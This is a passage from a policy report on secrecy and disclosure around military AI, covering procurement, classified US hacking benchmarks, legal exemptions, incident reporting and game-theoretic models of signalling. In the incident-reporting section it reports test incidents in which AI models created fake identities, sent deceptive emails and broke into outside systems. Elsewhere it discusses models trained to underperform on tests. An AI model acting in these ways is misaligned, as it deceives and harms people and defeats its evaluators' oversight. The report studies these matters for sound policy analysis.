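Claims about performance are even harder to check. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours for the same task. Reuters could not verify this. Even if the times are right, they do not measure the quality of the assessments.

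### How Chinese officials and scholars see it

Chinese leaders openly want an "intelligentised" military, in which AI supports everything from logistics to command. Qi Haotian, a contributor to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), connects this aim with two official deadlines. The PLA is to complete its basic modernisation by 2035 and become a world-class military by mid-century. Qi says Chinese policy combines this effort with prudence, human control and support for rules under the United Nations.

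Chinese officials have stated the policy most sharply when criticising the United States. In March 2026 a journalist asked the defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, about reports that the War Department had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Jiang replied that humans must keep control of all relevant weapon systems, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). In the fuller text in Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, he also warned against letting algorithms decide over life and death and opposed using an advantage in AI to seek absolute military hegemony. In September the defence minister, Dong Jun, urged all countries to strengthen their control over AI, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Министр обороны Китая призвал страны усилить контроль над ИИ* (2026).

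Chinese procurement does not clearly contradict these statements. Reuters found two dozen tenders and patents for drones that would recognise and track targets, or fly in formation, with little human intervention. These drones might still require a person's approval to attack, but outsiders cannot tell that from a tender. Jiang's principle also does not specify how much a person must understand or decide.

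Chinese fears about the American programme partly concern cyberattacks. China's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026) responded to reports that the War Department was talking with leading companies about AI tools that could search China's power grids and sensitive networks for weaknesses. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace. In the reports, a person familiar with the Pentagon's position described the plan as a response to Chinese activity, so each government was presenting the other as the original threat.

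The war with Iran added to the concern. According to *Could military AI use be on the agenda* (Wang, 2026), the US military used AI more extensively in that war than in any earlier one. *PLA Watch #18* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026) noted an increase that spring in PLA commentary on American wartime use of AI.

Qi worries most that better AI for reconnaissance and strikes could allow the stronger side to find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. The weaker side might then feel pressure to use its weapons before it lost them. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, so Chinese planners have particular reason to think about this. The PLA's requests for tools to find American submarines could cause similar worries in Washington, since some of those submarines carry nuclear missiles.

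Qi also argues that the two countries are in a worse position than the usual security dilemma, in which states that only want safety alarm each other by arming. Qi thinks each country fears falling behind but also wants to use AI to shift the military balance in its favour. If so, reassurance about peaceful intentions would not be enough to stop the competition. Qi still sees room for limited sharing of testing practices in future. Sun Chenghao, in the same collection, expects little mutual transparency about nuclear and other strategic capabilities in the near term.

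These scholars work at institutions in China and do not criticise Chinese policy, so their essays are better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to understand than of debates inside the PLA. American research also has a slant. McFaul and Bresnick use their findings to argue for tighter chip controls, and the Republican chairmen behind the House investigation want to restrict Chinese models in the United States.

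### Russia

Russia publishes much less information that outsiders can use. Its defence ministry announced in August 2022 that it had created a department for AI, but it has released few details about the department's budget or projects. Russian law permits closed tenders for defence purchases. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the government allowed more buyers to withhold their contracts from publication, partly to protect suppliers from Western sanctions.

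The war in Ukraine has produced physical evidence about Russian military AI, because Ukrainian engineers can take apart the drones that come down on their territory. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, which it said used AI to search for targets. The drone carried a Chinese-made computer built around an Nvidia module. Recovered hardware is harder to dispute than a manufacturer's claims, although Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to foreign parts in Russian weapons.

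Analysts can learn nothing from wreckage about the software used in a headquarters. It is unclear how far the Russian military uses large language models on secret networks, which models it has chosen and how much compute it can devote to them. An American or Chinese negotiator could therefore say more about Russia's drones than about its command systems.

### What each public record reveals

The three countries' records have different strengths:

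| Subject | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Main companies named | Winners of open tenders named | Some weapons makers known |
| Models on military networks | Developers named, versions mostly secret | Often named in requests | Mostly unknown |
| What the military wants | Broad purposes | Often very specific | Broad statements |
| Terms with developers | Partly public through lawsuits | Mostly unknown; open models may need none | Mostly unknown |
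| Performance in military work | Mostly secret | Developers' and researchers' own claims | Some evidence from the battlefield |
| Use in operations | Press reports and some official statements | Very little | Drones recovered in Ukraine |

US courts, Congress and freedom-of-information law can force officials to release documents and defend their claims, and no outsider can do that to the PLA. But the United States is not more open in every respect. In May 2026, the PLA listed the four model families it wanted on an internal network, while the War Department named its eight suppliers but not their models.

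More is known about American and Russian use of AI in operations than about Chinese use, but this has less to do with openness than with recent wars. American and Russian forces have used AI in wars where journalists, enemies and survivors can report on it, while China has not fought a major war since 1979. The shortage of evidence about Chinese use may therefore reflect secrecy, limited deployment or simply peace, and researchers cannot tell which from tenders.

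Spending figures can also be misleading. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI companies had a combined ceiling of $800 million, while the Chinese awards in the CSET sample totalled $535.5 million. Neither figure is close to a national total. The American one is a maximum that the military need not spend, for a few developers of advanced models, while the Chinese one covers more than 2,000 mostly small purchases, many of them unrelated to language models.

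Public information from China may also become scarcer. China has already restricted foreign access to company registers, court records and academic databases, and QOSHE warns that it could restrict military procurement records next. Closing the procurement site would make it harder for the PLA to find commercial companies outside the traditional defence industry, because it uses open notices to reach them.

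## Tests, laws and incident reports that stop at classified systems

People outside government learn about the safety of commercial AI mainly from published tests, legally required disclosures and incident reports. They learn far less from these sources once a model runs on a classified network. Since June 2026, the US government has also kept some of its tests of commercial models secret.

### The classified test for hacking ability

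On 2 June, President Trump signed the order behind these tests, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the War Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a secret method for measuring how well AI models can hack, and a voluntary arrangement for examining the strongest models early.

The order calls the method a "classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. Officials also use the process to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the decision but must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. Developers and researchers see the assessments only "as appropriate". The order calls the process classified, and Axios'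 *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* describes the threshold as classified too. This is plausible, because anyone who knew the threshold could work out a good deal about the test.

Under the voluntary part, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days and work with them to choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as the period before public release. A leaked earlier draft, which Trump decided at the last moment not to sign, allowed up to 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The final order rules out using section 3 as authority for a compulsory licence.

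The NSA decides which models are dangerously good at hacking, but it has an interest in the results because it is also a likely customer for those models. It breaks into foreign networks to collect intelligence, and has reportedly used Claude Mythos.

Section 3 covers commercial models before their release. It does not require anyone to test a copy that the military has retrained or the larger system that contains it. Nor does it require anyone to report how officers use either. Military networks have their own approval process, but its results are also secret.

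### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the voluntary framework had been finished by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official would not describe its contents, and said of unclassified materials in general that their status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day officials went through the framework with a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia. Three people familiar with the discussions said the White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. It was unclear whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner.

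Some of the framework's contents leaked at once. It applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security. Sources told Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the models stay in high-security storage, with detailed logs of who uses them, and employees have only limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own. If so, the framework would briefly restrict developers' internal use of their unreleased models, which most proposals for AI rules overlook. But officials reportedly asked for models that were nearly ready for launch, and a company may have used a model internally for months by then.

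The framework leaves out open models, including the Chinese ones that worry US officials. Nolan also found that makers of open models were unsure whether they could submit them voluntarily, and that some feared customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under freedom-of-information law in August and sued on 1 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents. The fullest account of the refusal, dated 30 October, is *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a small news site. The government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Its index lists the framework as a seven-page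 document dated 31 July, and another 28 records as messages to AI laboratories identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The first message is dated 25 June, so officials seem to have been approving partners five weeks before they finished the rules.

The government withheld the framework partly under a national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified records. That appears to conflict with the official's remark in August about unclassified material. The government may have classified the document in the meantime, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by early November.

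### Objections to the secrecy and the case for it

Critics of the decision include both supporters and opponents of AI regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter AI rules, said in a post quoted by Nolan that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what it contains. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published. In October two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced the text, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a rival bill, wants a civilian agency to oversee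 frontier AI in public.

The complaint about unequal treatment is well founded, because three large companies commented on a draft that most of their competitors had not seen. In Protect Democracy's own account, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) goes further and writes that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. Formally it is not, because a developer may decline to take part, but a company that wants government contracts may not feel free to do so a few months after the War Department excluded Anthropic. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters more to other states. If it does, a developer might be unable to let a British or European institute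 test a model that the NSA has designated.

There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. A developer that knows the tasks can prepare a model for them. Because a high score brings government scrutiny, a company might even train its model to fail the known tasks while keeping its hacking ability. Realistic hacking tasks may also draw on weaknesses in software that people still use, so publishing them would help attackers. A Semafor columnist adds that knowing a model's abilities early could give the United States an advantage in both cyberattack and defence.

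These arguments for secrecy apply to the tasks and the detailed scores, but not to the length of the review, the agencies taking part or the rules for choosing partners. The same columnist points out that no country approves medicines or tests car safety by a secret method, although he suspects the government has little to hide because it knows less about AI safety than the companies do.

The United States also tests AI more openly through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek. Before Trump signed the order, the centre agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Chinese officials can read the American assessment of DeepSeek,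 but not the NSA's assessments of American models. The civilian centre may also be losing some independence. Its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, and it has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

### Military exclusions in AI law

The European Union's AI Act (2024), the most detailed AI law in force, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. However, Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used "with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers private contractors as well as armies.

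The word "exclusively" limits this exclusion. According to the Act's preamble, a system built for the military comes under the law if somebody later uses it for civilian purposes or policing, even temporarily. A product sold for both military and civilian use is also covered. A company that offers a frontier model to European businesses must therefore give the AI Office information about that model, but it need not give the same information about a version it makes only for soldiers. The two versions can differ, as the War Department's use of Claude Gov illustrates.

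The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, a state "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", although it must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions. Defence is excluded without that condition: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The United States signed the treaty under President Biden, but China and Russia took no part in the negotiations.

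The United Nations also restricted its two newest AI bodies to the "non-military domain". In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess research on the risks and benefits of AI, and an annual Global Dialogue, at which governments discuss AI policy. The panel can summarise what researchers know about a public model's hacking ability, but its mandate does not cover an army's use of the same model. Despite this restriction, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

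Chinese law has a similar gap. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply only to services for the public, so a PLA unit that runs DeepSeek on its own servers falls outside them. China's Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to separate rules from the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces.

Legislators had practical reasons for these exclusions. EU members regard national security as their own responsibility, and several governments would probably have rejected a treaty that let a foreign body question their armed forces. But legislators did not create equivalent duties for military AI.

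### Voluntary rules for military AI

States have produced several political statements about military AI, none of them legally binding. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states agree to test military AI rigorously, train its users, have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

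The Declaration has two provisions on openness. One requires methods, data sources and documentation to be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel", meaning a military's own staff. In the other, states promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the Declaration's measures. Each government decides what is appropriate, and a general description of its policy would be enough. A state could meet both provisions without telling outsiders which models it uses or how they performed.

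The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Support from the great powers has fallen with each summit. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states supported a more specific "blueprint", but China did not. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

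In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI and asking the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The United States and China voted in favour, and Russia voted against.

| Instrument | United States | China | Russia | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes | No | No | "Appropriate information", as each state judges |
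| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | No duty |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Yes | No | No | No duty |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | No | No | No | No duty |
| UN resolution, December 2024 | Yes | Yes | Against | States may submit their views |

The two texts that both the United States and China supported are among the least demanding. A state could not use any of the five to insist that a rival answer questions about its classified AI.

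### Who hears about a failure

Several failures in civilian tests became public in the summer of 2026, some of which Nolan's newsletter describes. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. A Meta model broke into another company's systems after an outside tester misconfigured the test. At a security conference, OpenAI researchers explained how a group of agents that later breached the AI company Hugging Face had left one another notes and shared partial exploits. Other laboratories and other governments can learn from these accounts what kinds of failure to look for.

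Most of this information became public because companies chose to release it. In remarks published by the Institute for Law & AI, the institute's Mackenzie Arnold said that voluntary reports are not enough and called for mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents, and more insight into how companies use models internally.

Some compulsory reporting already exists, but it works poorly for classified systems. A 2025 California law requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. Anthropic cannot monitor Claude Gov after delivery, so it may never discover an incident on a military network. OpenAI's engineers inside the military might notice a failure, but they could not lawfully report classified details to a state office. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful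 activity of the federal government".

American defence contractors must tell the War Department within 72 hours about cyber incidents that affect certain military information. US military accident rules grade a mishap largely by injuries and the cost of damage, so they suit a drone crash better than an incident in which a language model invents a target and an officer corrects the error.

The department and the intelligence agencies must also give Congress some information. Intelligence chiefs must keep two committees informed of their activities, including any "significant intelligence failure", and the Secretary of War must notify the defence committees of sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours. Congress has also asked for a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. An AI failure can fit one of these categories, but lawmakers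 did not write them for AI failures. If an agent left a military network and entered a foreign company's computers, officials would have to decide whether it had carried out a cyber operation or malfunctioned, and they might not have to notify the defence committees of a malfunction. An agency also makes the first judgment about whether its own failure was significant.

Very little of this reaches the public. Members of Congress cannot freely repeat what they hear in a classified briefing. Journalists can request records, but the Freedom of the Press Foundation says US Central Command, which reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran, takes 1,011 days on average to process a request. At that pace, a request about a strike in March 2026 would get an answer around the end of 2028, which could be a refusal. The military has resisted requests about much less sensitive subjects. Democracy Defenders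 Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) describes a lawsuit on behalf of the news organisation The War Horse, which had asked how senior officers use generative AI tools.

The AI instruments described above give other states no right to a report. A warning might come through the new US-China incident channel, but neither government is publicly known to be required to send one. A Chinese unit would presumably report a failure up its chain of command to the Central Military Commission. Chinese journalists and courts are even less likely than American ones to make such a report public.

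### Whether the pacing proposals cover governments

In autumn 2026 the heads of leading AI companies proposed new limits on their own industry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic set out the most detailed plan in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants legislation requiring frontier laboratories to assess risks, admit outside testers and host evaluators on their premises. Under his plan, the government could block dangerous training, and a laboratory would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

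These duties fall on laboratories, so they would affect classified AI mainly through the companies that develop the models. If a law delayed a new Claude model, the military would get its version later as well. A law on frontier laboratories could in principle require outside tests of Claude Gov, since one of those laboratories makes it, but the evaluators would need security clearances and could not publish everything they found. Judging by the AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty, lawmakers would more probably exempt it. Rules for laboratories also would not bind a military that retrained a finished open model on its own servers. If a government trained a frontier model in secret, that same government would hold the power to block dangerous training.

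Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different agreement on 30 November, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Laboratories would set shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The suggested measure is how well a model predicts text. This agreement, too, would be among developers and would not include armies. A copy of a model retrained on secret documents might improve greatly at military work while its score on ordinary text hardly changed, and only people with clearance could test it on the secret documents.

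## When a state reveals a capability and what its silence tells a rival

No law or treaty entitles a rival to answers about a state's classified AI, so most of what the rival learns officially is what the state chooses to reveal. The rival can also draw conclusions from what the state leaves out, but how much it can conclude depends on why the state stayed silent.

### Why states do not simply tell each other

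In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why rational states ever fight when they could avoid the costs of war by settling beforehand. One of his two main answers is that leaders have private information about their forces and their willingness to fight, and reasons to misrepresent it.

In his example, two states can divide $100 peacefully or fight for all of it, and fighting costs each of them $20. If both are certain of winning, each expects to gain $80 from war and will accept no less, so no division of the $100 satisfies both. If they agreed on the odds, their minimum demands would total only $60, leaving $40 to share. With these numbers, a settlement becomes impossible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140 per cent.

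Both states would gain by comparing what they know, but talk alone does not help much. In Fearon's model, one state can announce what it would fight for before the other decides how much to demand. If the announcement carries no risk or penalty, a weak state will make the same one as a strong state, and the state making the demand learns nothing from it. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russian warnings that turned out to be sincere had little effect in Berlin.

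States may also hide their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and they refused to make real concessions. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan might have won a compromise by correcting the Russian estimate. But the Russians had no reason to believe a boast about the quality of Japanese troops, and a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

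Fearon admitted that nobody had fully worked out the theory behind this last motive. Gartzke (1999) adds in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance largely determines which disputes end in fighting. Secrecy about military AI therefore makes a dangerous misjudgment possible but not inevitable.

### Capabilities that survive disclosure

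Some weapons work only as long as the adversary does not know about them. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, call these "clandestine capabilities". A concealed capability gives the adversary no reason to back down, but revealing it lets the adversary prepare a counter.

Most earlier scholars thought states had little reason to reveal such capabilities, but Green and Long argue that long peacetime rivalries give them more. They expect a state to reveal a capability more readily if it could duplicate the capability by other means, and if it doubts that the adversary can find an effective response. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, discuss the further risk that disclosure may help the technology spread.

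A state has good reason to keep a single method of cyberattack secret. Suppose the United States had found a flaw in software that controls Chinese power stations. Any description precise enough to convince Beijing would also help Chinese engineers repair the flaw. A vague claim would protect the method but probably wouldn't convince Chinese officials, who would have heard such claims before. The United States would probably keep quiet unless it had many other ways into the same systems.

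A general capability is easier to demonstrate. If a state's model proves a famous theorem or gets the best score on a public test, a rival cannot undo the result with a patch, and the proof or score reveals none of the model's weights. But other developers learn that this level of ability is attainable, and they may imitate the model if they can buy access to it.

A software flaw loses its value once somebody repairs it, but a model that finds flaws can go on to find others. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000 in total (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). Anthropic gave up little by publishing the flaw after its repair, and outsiders gained solid evidence of the model's ability. A rival's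 best defence would be to search its own software with a comparable model, if it had one. This is close to the situation in which Green and Long expect disclosure.

### Why rivals usually treat silence as bad news

Economists have studied a similar choice for decades, mostly in cases where a seller knows more about a product than the customer does. In the early 1980s Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that a seller who can prove the quality of a product will usually reveal it. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021) summarises the result as full disclosure whenever the buyer understands the seller's motives.

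The reasoning also works for a state that wants to look strong. Suppose its capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and it can prove the true value without any drawback. A rival that hears nothing might start with an estimate of 0.5. Every state above 0.5 would then do better by disclosing, so only those below 0.5 would stay silent, and their average is 0.25. States above 0.25 then have a reason to disclose too. This repeats until only the weakest state has nothing to gain from disclosure. The rival can therefore treat silence as a sign of almost no capability, and nearly every state discloses to avoid that conclusion.

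The argument holds only if a state has evidence that its rival can check and can disclose it without any loss. Neither condition held for the Japanese government in 1904, and often neither holds for classified AI programmes, which also face a legal barrier.

### How secrecy rules weaken the inference

In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye analysed cases where a silent party may have had no choice. In his model, as *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) describes it, the informed side can either reveal the truth or say nothing. Dye assumed that some managers had no information to reveal, and that investors could not tell them from managers hiding bad results. A secrecy law similarly leaves a rival unable to tell a state that is hiding weakness from one whose officials would go to prison for speaking.

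A simple model illustrates the effect but is not an estimate for any real country. As before, capability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the state wants to look strong. With probability p, the law forbids the state to disclose anything, whatever its capability. The rival knows p but not whether the law applies in this case.

Call the rival's estimate after silence t. A state that is free to speak will do so only if its capability is above t, since otherwise silence makes it look better than the truth. A silent state may be under the legal ban, which has probability p and an average capability of 1/2. Or it may be free but below t, which has probability (1 − p)t and an average capability of t/2. The rival's estimate is the weighted average of these two cases:

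t = [p/2 + (1 − p)t²/2] / [p + (1 − p)t]

Multiplying out gives (1 − p)t² + 2pt − p = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√p − p) / (1 − p).

The total probability of silence is p + (1 − p)t, which simplifies to √p. The last column of the table shows the opposite case, in which the state wants to look restrained.

| Chance that the law forbids disclosure | Chance of silence | Estimate after silence if the state wants to look strong | Estimate after silence if the state wants to look restrained |
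|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Even a 10 per cent chance that the law bans disclosure raises the rival's estimate of a silent state's capability from 0 to 0.24. At 90 per cent the estimate is 0.49, almost the same as the 0.5 that the rival assumed before the silence. Because the rival cannot tell whether a state is silent by choice or by law, a state at 0.1 that chooses silence and a state at 0.95 that is banned from disclosing both look about average at that level. The rival should still put the chance that a silent state is above 0.9 at 9.5 per cent, barely less than the 10 per cent it started with.

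Silence about military AI is probably among the least informative kinds, because secrecy rules in China and the United States cover both successes and failures. Beijing can learn very little about American military AI from the Pentagon's silence.

Governments tend to classify the capabilities they value most, whereas secrecy in the model is random. If the law instead covers every capability above 0.8 and nothing below it, states between about 0.43 and 0.8 disclose, while the weakest and the strongest stay silent. The rival's average estimate after silence is also about 0.43, but an intelligence agency that reported only this average would badly mislead its government, because every silent state is either weaker than that or above 0.8. Silence raises the chance that a state is above 0.8 from 20 to 32 per cent.

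### When a state wants to look restrained

In arms control, a government often wants to show how little it has done. For instance, it may want a rival to believe that it has not trained a model for attacks on nuclear command systems. The argument then applies in reverse. A state with little to hide gains by proving it, the next most restrained state follows, and the rival suspects the worst of any state that stays silent. Without secrecy laws, the rival's estimate of a silent state's capability would be 1. If there is an even chance that the law bans disclosure, the estimate is 0.59, and a state free to disclose does so only if its capability is below that level.

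The same government may want to look strong to deter an attack and restrained to obtain an agreement. At p = 0.5, a rival that assumes the first motive will estimate a silent state's capability at 0.41, and one that assumes the second will estimate it at 0.59. The government cannot control which motive its rival assumes. American officials might say nothing about a cyber model only to protect their methods, while one Chinese analyst infers that the model failed and another that it is already inside Chinese networks.

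Restraint is also harder to prove than capability, because one successful demonstration can show that a capability exists, but no single demonstration can show that it does not. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) studies a sender who gathers evidence in private. Some kinds of evidence in the paper work like certificates for passing a threshold, so the sender can claim a lower threshold than the one it reached but never a higher one. An AI laboratory can likewise make a capable model perform badly in front of visitors, but it cannot make a weak model perform well on demand.

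### Why a true selection may not build trust

A state can mislead a rival while revealing only true facts, by choosing which ones to reveal. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), a sender begins without evidence, privately decides which experiments to run, and then decides which results to show. The receiver therefore has to consider both the results the sender may have withheld and the experiments the sender may have chosen not to run. A government could run a model through easy safety tests, publish the results accurately, and avoid the test it expected the model to fail.

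Suppose a model breaks its rules in half of all test runs. A government that makes ten runs will have at least one clean result to publish 99.9 per cent of the time. If a rival could choose five runs and see the outcome of each, all five would be clean only about 3 per cent of the time. All of these results would be genuine, but only the runs the rival chose would give it useful evidence about the model.

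A true but vague statement can also benefit the sender. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines when a sender can withhold some of its checkable evidence and still do as well as if it had committed to a disclosure rule in advance. Suppose a rival will agree to talks if it estimates a state's capability at 0.6 or more. Every state above 0.2 can prove that it is "at least 0.2". The average of that group is 0.6, so the rival agrees to talk with all of them, including a state at 0.21.

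Some governments reveal capabilities to harm a competitor. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure*, a study for a Washington defence think tank, discusses revealing weapons so that rivals spend money on countermeasures without fully understanding what they face. A Chinese planner who has read such American strategy papers has good reason to ask what spending a voluntary American disclosure is meant to provoke.

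### What makes a partial disclosure credible

A state can trust a rival's partial disclosure more if a false one would have done the rival too much harm to be worth making. Fearon argues that a signal must have a drawback that might deter a weaker or less determined state from sending it. His examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and making public commitments that would embarrass a leader who backed down. In cyber operations, a state could reveal a valuable flaw and let its rival repair it, though a state that knows of dozens of similar flaws loses less by doing this than a state that knows of only one. To signal restraint, a step has to set back a state that is secretly racing more than one that is not. Switching off a large group of advanced chips would do this better than a speech, although the rival would have to confirm that the chips stayed off.

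Evidence that the rival can check may take little effort to produce. Anthropic could not publish most of the flaws Mythos Preview found, because more than 99 per cent of them were still unrepaired, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". They therefore published hashes of some of the secret documents. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. In practice nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash or produce a different file with the same hash. When Anthropic later releases a document, anyone can confirm that the company had already written it in April. Anthropic promised to release each document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

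A government could publish the hash of a classified test report, then release the report years later or show it to a rival during a dispute. The rival could check the report against the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it since the hash was published. But the hash would not prove that the tests were honest or that the government had not withheld less flattering reports. The government could also refuse to reveal the report later.

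The selection problem disappears only if someone other than the sender controls the sample. *Covert learning and disclosure* mentions a trusted third party who certifies that the sender has withheld nothing it found. Anthropic took a small step in this direction by paying outside security experts to review 198 of Claude Mythos Preview's reports of security flaws. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89 per cent of cases and were within one level in 98 per cent. But Anthropic hired the experts, and the reports came from its own testing. An evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, is stronger evidence because a government body chose the tests. It found that the model was a step up from earlier frontier models, at a time when such abilities were already improving rapidly.

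China is unlikely to accept a close American ally as a neutral tester. A rival that wanted to choose the sample itself would need access to the model, which could expose other secrets.

### Revealing information on condition

A state may be willing to disclose a secret if it knows how the other side will use the information. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, study this possibility using two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Country 1 proposes how to divide it, and Country 2 either accepts or fights. Country 1 does not know whether Country 2's army is weak or strong, or which of two places is Country 2's weak point. An inspection would prove the army's strength but also reveal the weak point.

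Suppose, for example, that a strong Country 2 would win a war with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3, that the territory is worth 1, and that each side loses 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 to a strong Country 2 and 0.2 to a weak one. Country 1 can offer 0.6, which either type would accept, or 0.2, which only a weak one would accept. If q is the probability that Country 2 is strong, offering 0.2 gives Country 1 an average of 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q, while offering 0.6 leaves it with 0.4. Country 1 therefore does better by offering 0.2 whenever q is below two-thirds, but if Country 2 is in fact strong, it rejects that offer and the two countries fight.

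A strong Country 2 could allow the inspection and receive the offer of 0.6. But Country 1 would also learn where the weak point was and attack it, leaving Country 2 worse off than if it had gone to war without revealing anything. So Country 2 does not disclose its strength, even though it could prove it. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that Country 2 open its army to inspection only if Country 1 has already bound itself to offer 0.7 and to leave the weak point alone. Country 1 then receives 0.3 and Country 2 receives 0.7, compared with 0.2 and 0.6 in the war.

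In the formal version, each side submits a commitment device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other side's device. Each device reveals its side's secret and cooperates if the other device will do the same. Otherwise it withholds the secret and punishes the other side. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome, including efficient ones, that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself even if the others tried to punish it.

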